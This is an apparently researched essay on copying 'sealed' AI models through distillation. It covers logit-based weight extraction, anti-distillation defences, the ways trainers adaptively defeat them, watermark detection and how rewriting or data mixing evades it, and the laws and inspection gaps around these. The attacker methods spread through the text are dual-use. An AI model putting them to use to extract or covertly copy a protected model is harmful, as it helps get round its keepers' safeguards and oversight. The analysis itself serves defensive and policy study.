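W is the table of weights in the model's last layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, that layer's input, h, has 1,024 entries, so every list of 151,936 scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns of W. Someone who collects slightly more than 1,024 lists can find the model's internal width and then work out W up to a change of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this structure to recover the last layer of a production model through its public interface. One layer can't run alone, but written text provides no similarly direct way to recover any of the weights.

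Services usually reveal only the top few probabilities, often 5 or 20. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out how much this hides. Suppose a service shows the raw scores of the top K tokens out of V, and the lowest score shown is τ. Each hidden token scores τ at most, so together the hidden tokens could have any share of the probability from zero up to

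U = (V − K) · exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K) · exp(τ))

where Z is the sum of exp(score) over the tokens shown. With 20 tokens shown, U averaged 0.91, because some 150,000 hidden tokens add up even if each is very unlikely. That is the worst case. The hidden tokens' true share averaged only 0.18, and a service that shows actual probabilities gives that share away, since they must add up to one.

They then tested how much skill gets through. The teacher was a copy of Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. This training raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. The student was a copy of the same model without that training.

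| What the student learned from | Student's score | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top few probabilities, on the questions only | 8.8% | 12% |
| All probabilities, on the questions only | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written answers with working | 43.0% | 96% |

The student trained on written answers did best because the other two received only the teacher's predictions about the questions, with no worked solutions. A student given both written answers and probabilities scored 45.7%, about the teacher's own level. Probabilities therefore add something to the same text, but a keeper who hides them and still releases worked answers protects very little. A student from another model family would probably have recovered less.

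Among written outputs, full reasoning traces help a student model most, and bare answers usually help least. Summaries fall in between, and the big commercial services now show them instead of the full reasoning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got around this by having a weak model write plausible full reasoning from the summary and final answer. The reconstruction didn't need to match the original. After further reinforcement learning, students trained on these reconstructions improved about as much as students trained on full traces. Users can also extract the hidden reasoning itself, as they did with OpenAI's models in July.

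### How much commercial outputs taught a small student

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's open 3-billion-weight model, on outputs from three commercial models, including the reasoning those services show. The last row of the table comes from their main experiments, which used one of DeepSeek's open student models as the teacher. That model has 7 billion weights, and its full reasoning was visible. MATH contains harder, competition-style problems.

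| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions with bare answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Open model with 7 billion weights | 57% | 15% |

Probably only a small part of the GSM8K gain is new skill. Training on the reasoning mostly taught the student to write out its working. The starting score of below 1% can't be a fair measure of the arithmetic the model knows. Meta published a score of 77.7% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, tested with eight worked examples in the prompt. That version had extra training, so the comparison isn't exact, but both versions share the same pre-training. The raw version probably failed because it didn't work through the problem and state an answer in the expected form. Training on bare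 answers would fix the form, but it would also teach the student to answer in one step, which is hard even for a model that can do each sum.

The last row supports the same conclusion. The student gained about as much from a small open model as from the commercial models, so the gain can't have depended on knowledge found only in frontier models.

On MATH, the commercial outputs beat bare answers by only 1 to 5 points. Reasoning traces can still matter on hard problems, since DeepSeek's student models learned a great deal of competition mathematics from R1's traces. The student model in this test was small, and in the main experiments the teacher's answers stopped at about 1,000 tokens, a fifth of the average length of R1's examples.

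### Choosing words that train a student badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known way to alter the text. The method changes how words are sampled from the teacher model but leaves its weights unchanged.

1. The keeper can't know which student the text will end up training, so the keeper picks a small open model as a stand-in, called the proxy, and a test of the skill to protect.
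2. The keeper calculates, once, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would raise its loss on that test fastest.
3. The keeper makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts its weights a tiny distance ε in that direction, so this copy is slightly worse at the skill.
4. Before the teacher writes each token, both proxies read the text so far, and the keeper compares the probabilities they give to every candidate token: Δ = (log p_worse − log p_proxy) / ε.
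5. The teacher draws its next token with probability proportional to exp(log p_teacher / T + λΔ), where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

The comparison in the fourth step estimates how much worse the proxy would become if it trained on a given token. Measuring this directly would be impractical, because it would take a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary. But for small changes, the effect of training on a token is proportional to the inner product ⟨∇ℓ, ∇log p⟩, where ℓ is the loss on the test and p is the proxy's probability for the token. The same inner product gives the rate at which that token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse. So the tokens that are more likely in the worse copy are also the ones that would make a student worse.

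Suppose the teacher has just written "12 rows of 8 seats make 96" and is choosing the next word with T = 1. The numbers here are invented.

| Word | Teacher's probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.35 |
| therefore | 0.38 | +0.5 | 0.60 |
| raid | 0.02 | +1.0 | 0.05 |

The teacher mostly swaps one good word for another, and a reader wouldn't notice. But a nonsense word has also become more than twice as likely, so some will appear over hundreds of tokens. The method doesn't check that the text is still correct, and relies on the teacher's own probabilities to keep it sensible.

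Savani and colleagues tested this with a proxy and a student from different model families. The teacher could still get 70% of its answers right while writing text that made a student trained on it do worse than one with no training. When they degraded the text by raising the sampling temperature instead, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did as badly.

Later versions are designed to damage the text less. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one that changes only a few influential parts of each trace and accounts for how easily a trainer could spot the changes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that the teacher's accuracy is a poor measure of the harm to users, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be too garbled to follow.

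### When the trainer adapts

These tests assumed that the trainer uses every answer unchanged. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), nobody can say whether such a defence works without first stating what the attacker can do.

Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game. Let v(x, y) be the value to a student of training on answer y to question x. The keeper first chooses which answers the released model tends to give, while staying close to the original model. The trainer then chooses which of the released answers to emphasise. They prove that the best choices have a simple form:

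released(y | x) ∝ original(y | x) · exp(−λ · v(x, y))

emphasised(y | x) ∝ released(y | x) · exp(η · v(x, y))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger λ lets the keeper move further from the original, and a larger η lets the trainer be more selective. Antidistillation sampling is roughly the first formula, with v estimated from the proxy's gradients. The trainer can similarly estimate whether learning from each answer would reduce the student's loss on some held-out questions, then give the useful answers more weight. This takes no further queries to the teacher.

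They also derived a defence that needs less computation by measuring v as the gap between the teacher's and the proxy's log-probabilities. The first formula then becomes a blend, original^(1−γ) · proxy^γ, where γ is the proxy's share. This blend steers the teacher away from words that only a strong model would choose. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write |
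|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blend with the proxy | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Against the adaptive trainer, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by only five points, while also lowering accuracy for honest users by five points and nearly tripling their waiting time. On MATH, both defences cut the ordinary student's accuracy from 15% to 9%, but the adaptively trained student still reached 13%. Discarding traces that contained obvious junk recovered much less accuracy than reweighting did. A more capable attacker could do all this and more, so these figures understate the leakage.

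The method also needs careful tuning. When they switched to a smaller proxy at the same strength, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21% until they found a new setting. Some of its traces on ordinary problems had long runs of one repeated word. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade how easily a person could check each step, and it rated the blended traces higher.

Javaheri and colleagues let the trainer follow distillation with reinforcement learning, as real developers do. They trained students with half a billion weights on traces with low, mild and high levels of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% respectively. The defence appeared to work immediately after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students trained on the low and mild levels almost matched a student trained on undefended traces, and outperformed one trained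 only with reinforcement learning. The high level did lasting harm, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. They thought even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept.

During a halt, this repair would be harder for a trainer with a large student model, because reinforcement learning on the scale DeepSeek used could exceed the limit for unreported training. The limit would not be an obstacle with a student as small as theirs.

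### Rewriting, shared randomness, decoys and noise

A keeper can let the model finish and then rewrite its reasoning, instead of steering each word. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that with this method, student models' scores fell to about 10% on a general knowledge test, close to random guessing. In the published results on GSM8K, the student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Allouah and colleagues later examined the released training data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The method had therefore deleted most of the reasoning, and honest users would lose nearly all of the explanation, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

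*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that doesn't lower the quality of individual answers. A model uses random numbers to pick its words. Under the scheme, the first question that any account asks about a topic gets one fixed set of random numbers, the second question gets another, and so on. Each account still gets normal, varied answers, but someone who pools answers from 50 accounts finds many near-duplicates. In the simplest case, 50 accounts yield no more distinct answers than one does, and the theoretical limit on the error of a student model trained on them is about seven times (√50) as high as with independent answers.

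In practice the effect was milder. Training on ordinary answers raised a Llama student's GSM8K score from 43.6% to 73.4%, while training on coupled answers raised it to 62.7%. Across five comparisons the scheme removed between 19% and 44% of the student's gain, though the experiments used ten wordings of every question, which favoured the scheme. A person with one account is no worse off under the scheme. Researchers who legitimately query from many accounts would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access.

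Decoys waste the attacker's questions. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, built a web of 1,500 true but useless facts for each subject, such as obsolete medical theories. When an account's questions start to look like harvesting, the system adds a passing mention of one of these facts to its answers. If the attacker's program asks about whatever the last answer mentioned, it then starts asking about the decoys. After 500 queries to GPT-4.1, the attacker's copy agreed with the original on 37.8% of test questions on average, compared with 44.0% without the defence. None of 8,242 ordinary questions triggered the defence, and the researchers measured no loss for honest users.

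This defence is narrow, though. On medical questions, splitting the queries over 20 sessions reduced its effect from 8.2 points to 1.1. A trainer with a fixed list of questions, like the one Muennighoff and colleagues used, would hardly be affected.

Calibrated degradation applies to services that return scores, such as the model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the scores sent to suspicious accounts, after calculating how much noise will lower accuracy to a chosen level. At their strongest setting, the teacher's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 72.0% to 53.1%. A student with 3 billion weights started at 64.2%. Training on the clean scores raised it to 67.8%, while training on the noisy scores lowered it to 62.9%. The smallest student still improved slightly with the noisy scores.

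Other users get clean scores, but someone the system flags by mistake loses about a quarter of the model's accuracy. An attacker can also average out the noise. In a test on images, asking each question 16 times restored the student model's performance almost completely. The keeper can prevent this for exact repeats by giving the same question the same noise every time, but not for rephrased questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test the method on free text, which is what most users of a sealed model would want.

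### Simpler edits compared

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of cruder defences that any service could apply to a model's finished output. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts, and the student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on those answers. The table shows five of the nine versions.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Share of the teacher's mathematics score lost |
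|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 4% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that gave much protection, and it did so only in mathematics. It did not help in programming, probably because the code already contains the working. A government that sealed a model for its skill at finding software flaws therefore has little reason to rely on hiding the reasoning.

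The 84% loss in the teacher's score, from 78.4% to 12.6%, looks suspicious, because a filter that deletes the reasoning after the model has finished should leave the final answer as correct as before. The filter may have lost or damaged many of the answers too. If so, the loss of accuracy from hiding reasoning and the protection it gives are both smaller than the figures in the table.

Jiang also doesn't give the student's scores before training, so it isn't clear how much the undefended answers had taught the student. The attacker was the most naive kind, who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. An attacker who checked the mathematics could discard the wrong answers.

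### Altered answers from a sealed model

Withholding probabilities is the easiest of these measures to recommend for a sealed model. Few doctors or engineers would miss them, and withholding them rules out the most direct attacks on the weights. Hiding the reasoning also makes sense for users who only need a result, such as a diagnosis code. But many approved users need an explanation before they can rely on an answer, and a good explanation is also useful for training a student model. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where omitting steps would hurt an honest researcher as much as an attacker.

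Methods that lower accuracy are hard to justify. A company might accept five more wrong answers in every hundred to protect its lead, but a keeper who let a hospital use the model for diagnoses could hardly do the same. Defences triggered by suspicious behaviour, such as decoys and added noise, might never switch on in the earlier example of 50 researchers, because those approved users never did anything suspicious.

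Safety researchers who want to know whether the model is hiding its intentions look for odd word choices and gaps in its reasoning. Antidistillation sampling produces both, which would ruin the experiment because the researchers couldn't tell the model's own oddities from those the keeper introduced.

Even the lossless scheme could mislead researchers. If two laboratories independently put similar questions to the model, shared random numbers would make their results agree more often than independent results would, and the laboratories might mistake this agreement for a successful replication. The scheme also does nothing to stop a single researcher from collecting a thousand solutions through one account.

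Antidistillation sampling might have one good use, which is protecting a skill other than the one the user is asking about. A sealed model could perhaps answer questions about diagnosis in words chosen to make a student model trained on the answers worse at designing pathogens. The experiments described here didn't try this, and the keeper would need a good test of the dangerous skill. The student's trainer would also have years to find a way around the protection.

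Rewording protects neither the smallest outputs nor research findings. A pass-or-fail grade has no wording to alter, and a keeper who falsified grades would mislead the honest researcher who asked for them. The value of a research finding is all in its meaning. Jiang found that paraphrasing an answer without changing its content left its value for training intact. The same is even more plainly true of a finding such as a cheaper way to train models, because if an approved reader can understand the method, so can anyone who later gets hold of the page.

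## Finding and restricting copies on the receiving side

The keeper of a sealed model can't take back an answer once it has left the model, but governments could search for student models trained on such answers and pass laws restricting models based on the source of their training data. Current tests for this kind of training work well against careless trainers but poorly against careful ones. The laws so far either don't take into account which model produced the training data or deal with people who got access by fraud, which a sealed model's approved users wouldn't need to commit.

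### Watermarks that survive training

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The keeper picks a secret key. Before the model writes each token, software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The model is then more likely to choose candidates with high numbers. The text reads normally because, without the key, nobody can tell these numbers from the random ones a model would ordinarily use to choose tokens.

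Someone with the key can recompute r for each token in a text and score it as −log(1 − r). In ordinary text the scores average 1, and the total S over L tokens has a standard deviation of √L, so

z = (S − L) / √L

gives the number of standard deviations by which a text exceeds chance. If 10,000 tokens average 1.05, z is 5, which would happen by luck less than once in a million texts.

In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues found that a student model picks up the watermark pattern from its teacher's text, and they called such students radioactive. Their test needs only text that the suspect model writes. It counts only places where the preceding tokens also occur in the teacher's text, because the student could have learned the pattern only there. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) showed that the test loses most of its power if the trainer collects answers at a low temperature,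 or if the watermark depends on three preceding tokens instead of one.

Their own test also needs only the suspect's text, but it uses all of it:

1. The teacher answers 512 questions with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoy keys that nobody has ever used.
2. For each key, software calculates the direction in which training on those answers would move the weights of a small ordinary model.
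3. It removes the part of each direction that unrelated models' answers also produce, such as the usual style of worked mathematics.
4. The suspect answers about 1,900 other questions, and the software calculates its direction in the same way.
5. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely they match the suspect.

The p-value, the probability of a result this strong from an innocent model, is

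p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to land at any rank, so it ranks first in only one test in a thousand. Preparing the keys takes about 450 hours on one AI chip, and testing each suspect takes less than two more hours.

Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 students, built from 24 starting models and trained on 1,900 mathematics solutions each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the 2024 test. With three preceding tokens, they caught 45%, compared with 1.3% for the older test. Most of the students they missed had failed to learn the mathematics. But one family with 8 billion weights solved 87% of school arithmetic problems after training, and with three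 preceding tokens they caught only 24% of its students.

The table shows the share of students caught with the three-token watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the trainer takes additional steps.

| What the trainer did | Students caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the answers as they were | 99% |
| Collected the answers at a low temperature | 51% |
| Compressed the student to eight bits per weight | 99% |
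| Followed up with reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 93% |
| Followed up with ordinary training on code and science | 1% |
| Had another model rewrite the answers lightly | 70% |
| Had another model rewrite them moderately | 0% |
| Mixed in nine times as much unmarked text | about 1% |

The rewriting results come from only 20 students each, but they are unfavorable to the keeper. An ordinary open model did the rewriting, and students trained on the rewritten answers solved over 77% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals.

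Chang and colleagues did not test the case where one student learns from the sealed model and then writes the training text for a second student. The second student would train only on text in which the watermark's pattern is already faint, so the watermark would probably work about as poorly as it does against rewriting.

Mixing also limits the use of a separate key for each approved user. Separate keys would let a keeper trace a copy to whoever leaked the answers, but if 50 researchers' files ended up in one training set, each key would mark about 2% of the text, far below what the test can find. A key shared by all users would still be detectable after this pooling, but it wouldn't identify the leaker.

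Inspectors also have to guess which subject the student was trained in. Tests caught students trained on competition-style mathematics only 10% of the time with school arithmetic, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general chat. A clean result in one subject is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### What inspectors gain from the weights and the log

Inspectors who can examine the suspect model's weights do much better. A version of the 2024 test feeds the suspect model the answers it may have trained on and checks which token it predicts next at each point. This caught 95% of the students that had trained further on code and science, which the text-only test had almost entirely missed. Chang and colleagues call the test idealised because a company accusing a rival doesn't know which answers the rival kept. The keeper of a sealed model would know much more, because they could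 log every answer it released.

They also caution that this result shows that the student memorized the answers, not that a watermark persists in its weights. The distinction hardly matters to the keeper, since memorization is good evidence that the student was trained on the answers. But the test caught only 25% of students when the trainer had moderately rewritten the answers and inspectors had only the originals. It caught 95% with the rewritten versions, but only the trainer would have those.

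A low false-alarm rate can also mislead when there are many suspects. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one public website. Testing all of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 80 innocent models, quite possibly more than the number of real copies. The stated rate is also only an average over keys. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key in Chang and colleagues' experiments wrongly flagged 4.3% of clean models, but the worst flagged about 26%. Some of that spread is due to chance, since even a set of 1,000 perfectly calibrated keys would probably include one with a rate of around 13%. A keeper should still test its key on many models known to be innocent before accusing anyone.

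Watermarks are easy to add and do little harm to honest users, so a keeper should probably use one. Anthropic already watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. But a watermark needs a reasonable amount of text whose wording can vary, so pass-or-fail grades can't carry one.

### Private knowledge and similar behaviour

In 2021 Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed dataset inference, which tests a suspect model for knowledge it could hardly have got elsewhere. A model is usually more confident about examples it trained on than about similar ones it has never seen, and a copy partly inherits this difference. The owner runs the suspect on both private training examples and unseen ones, then tests whether the difference in confidence is too large to be chance. This requires either the suspect's weights or a great many queries. With image classifiers, Maini and colleagues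 could identify a stolen model with more than 99% statistical confidence while revealing only 50 private examples.

This would probably work less well for a sealed language model. Such models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they are only slightly more confident on that text than on text they haven't seen. A student trained on permitted answers about medicine would also have little chance to pick up the sealed model's confidence about other subjects.

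The keeper could instead plant a detectable pattern in the sealed model's answers. Suppose the answers contain 100 harmless arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good examples illustrates a point, and the keeper decides each one by tossing a coin. A model that never saw the answers would match about 50 of the choices, and would match 70 or more by luck only about once in 25,000 times. The choices would survive rewording, and an intermediate student could pass them on. But a student trained on only a few thousand answers, or on a mixture in which those answers are a small part, might reproduce too few of the choices to be detected.

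Similarity tests need no preparation by the keeper. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes one that trains pairs of models on the same questions. One model in each pair learns from the teacher's solutions, and the other from different correct solutions. The tester then asks which group the suspect resembles, by adding up the evidence from each question:

Λ = Σᵢ log [ P(behaviour on question i if distilled) / P(behaviour on question i if independent) ]

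If the suspect's operator reveals probabilities, the tester can measure the probability that the suspect gives to the teacher's text. Otherwise the tester measures how often the suspect would write the same token as the teacher. The two groups' results didn't overlap in the experiment, so the test made no errors of either kind. But the testers had trained both groups themselves, and a real suspect's starting model and training recipe might not resemble those of either group.

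*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the suspect model with several possible teachers. If there are ten teachers and any resemblance is random, each should be closest to the suspect on about a tenth of the questions. A teacher named in advance would be closest on at least 35 of 200 questions by chance in fewer than one in a thousand tests. But the paper warns that with about 200 questions, even a negligible resemblance can be statistically significant, including for models that were not distilled. Its test therefore detects distillation only if two separate sets of questions point to the same teacher and the resemblance on each set exceeds a threshold calibrated beforehand at the 5% level.

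Models built without deliberate copying still resemble each other because they are trained on much of the same public text, such as textbooks and popular answers to programming questions. The web also contains a great deal of text generated by ChatGPT and Claude, which may be why some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Developers share ready-made training sets too, so two companies that have never queried a given model may both have trained on thousands of its answers.

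Few of a sealed model's answers would be on the public web, which helps in identifying copies. But the model may have a close relative on sale, as Mythos 5.2 does in Fable 5.2. A student model lawfully trained on the relative would look very much like a student of the sealed model, and only a separate watermark or planted secrets could distinguish them. Rewriting the answers or mixing them with other data should weaken tests that compare exact words. If a copy was trained through an intermediate student, a test for the closest teacher could easily identify that student instead of the sealed model.

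On present evidence, these tests are good enough to justify an inspection, but a finding of guilt should require more, such as the training data.

### Counting the teacher's computing

Most proposed limits on AI training count only the computing that goes into one model, so a distilled student appears to have taken little. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes counting every computation that could have changed the finished model, including data preparation and the training of any model that supplied the data, such as a distilled student's teacher. The count continues back through earlier models and stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material.

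Suppose a sealed model has a trillion weights, uses all of them for each token, and took 10^27 FLOP to train. A student model with 37 billion active weights trains on 6.4 billion tokens of the sealed model's answers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a report above 10^22 FLOP. The table compares three ways of counting the student's compute with that threshold.

| What the rule counts | FLOP added | Running total | Report needed? |
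|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × 37 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | No |
| Also writing the answers | 2 × 1 trillion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^22 | Yes, narrowly |
| Also training the sealed model | 10^27 | about 10^27 | Yes, by a factor of 100,000 |

The second result depends on the sealed model's design. If that model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, the total would be 2.7 × 10^21 and nobody would have to report it. The third result is the same for any design and any number of answers, so even a student trained on a thousand solutions inherits the full 10^27.

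That makes Aguirre's method the only one of the three that would catch a small transfer, but it would also catch far too much. Read literally, it would count a frontier model's training toward a hobbyist's model trained on web pages that the frontier model helped to write. A workable law would need a minimum amount of teacher text, and trainers would then aim to stay just below it. A trainer could also pay people to edit the answers so that they no longer count. Aguirre's method probably misses research findings entirely, because a person who understands a better training technique will normally rewrite it before using it.

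Pistillo and Villalobos analysed the same loophole in February 2025. They estimated that distillation and related methods can produce a comparable model with as little as about a tenth of the computing. A developer could therefore train a powerful "Incognito" model, never release it, and sell a distilled version that falls below the legal threshold. They suggested that regulators could either apply the rules to any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold or lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models.

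The first remedy suits a sealed model well, because everyone already knows the teacher is above any threshold. The second would do little, because lowering a limit from 10^24 to 10^23 would still leave it about 70 times higher than the computing this student needs. The tenfold figure is also rough, since it comes partly from comparisons of model size. In one direct comparison they cite, distillation saved 60% of the computing, a factor of 2.5.

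### The laws as they stand

New York came close to adopting the first remedy. The original version of its RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI models, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered smaller models with similar capabilities distilled from those, whether the developer used the larger model itself or only its output. But the law applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It would therefore not have covered a small team that distilled a model cheaply.

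New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley explains that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost threshold, bringing the definition into line with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A student model trained with well under 10^26 operations will then fall outside the definition, regardless of which model it was distilled from.

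The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A recital to the Act counts synthetic data generation toward that total, as do the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. This corresponds roughly to the second row of the table. Generating the answers takes little computing compared with 10^25 FLOP, so including it would rarely change a distilled student's status. Nearly all the computing goes into training the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that the Act does not address model reuse.

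The US federal government has treated distillation as a national security issue. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The office promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable, but the memorandum itself imposes no penalties.

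The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, introduced in the House on 15 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes its three main measures: regular assessments of extraction attacks, a public list of those responsible, and authority to impose sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in May that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. The Center for Data Innovation supports the aim but wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

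The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A separate bipartisan bill would have the federal standards institute write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing consequences for illicit extraction.

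The government also has existing powers, but they may be too limited. The Commerce Department can put foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the department had not listed any company over distillation. CNAS points out that a listing might not stop an American company from letting a listed company query its models, because the department doesn't count access to a model over the internet as an export it controls. CNAS proposes that the president use emergency economic powers to ban such access directly.

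All of this assumes an outsider who got in by deception. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. A researcher who takes home 5,000 permitted answers from a sealed model was authorised to receive them all, and may well work for an ally. A halt agreement would need its own rule, probably one that forbids training on a sealed model's outputs without approval, no matter how the trainer obtained them.

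### Inspecting the student's training

Such a rule would be easiest to enforce in training runs that developers have to declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposals for verifying AI agreements, lists two ways to check a declaration. The developer can supply a cryptographic proof of what it ran, or inspectors can rerun parts of the training and see whether they get the same result. Either would help confirm that the developer used the data it declared.

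Inspectors could then compare that data with the keeper's log. Carrying the log itself would be risky, since it would make an excellent training set. CNAS suggests that companies share hashes (short digital fingerprints) of suspicious prompts, and a keeper could likewise give inspectors hashes of passages from the model's answers. This would catch copied text with hardly any false alarms, provided that the passages were long and distinctive. It would miss rewritten text, but inspectors could also ask where each part of the data came from and interview the people who made it. A developer with a million worked solutions and no record of who wrote them would need to explain where they came from.

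Small training runs are the biggest gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail as the computing needed for dangerous training falls. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip installation fits in a 12-metre container.

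A trainer can distil a useful student on sixteen H100s, about 600 times fewer than the 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably find. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, they would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than a typical fast charger for electric cars. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that around a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A tenfold improvement would lower the threshold to 1,000 chips, still about 60 times the size of a sixteen-chip cluster.

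The thresholds in most proposals are too high to cover the student model in the table. Of the eight proposals compared, four set limits on training. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, but the lowest limit in the other three is 10^25 FLOP, about 7,000 times what the student needs.

In a country outside the agreement, inspectors can't rerun anything or ask anyone about data. Members could watch from satellites, restrict exports of chips and deny the country access to their cloud computing. These measures would hamper large training runs, but a small cluster already there would be enough for distillation, and someone could email the sealed model's answers to the people running it. Whistleblowers would probably be the best source of evidence.

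Inspection is also of little use for outputs that are public. If an approved researcher publishes 5,000 answers as an appendix to a paper, anyone can train on them, and many developers will do so unknowingly when they collect text from the web. A watermark might correctly identify dozens of student models whose developers had done nothing wrong. Governments could order the developers to delete those models, but, as with the sealed model, nobody could prove that the last copy was gone.
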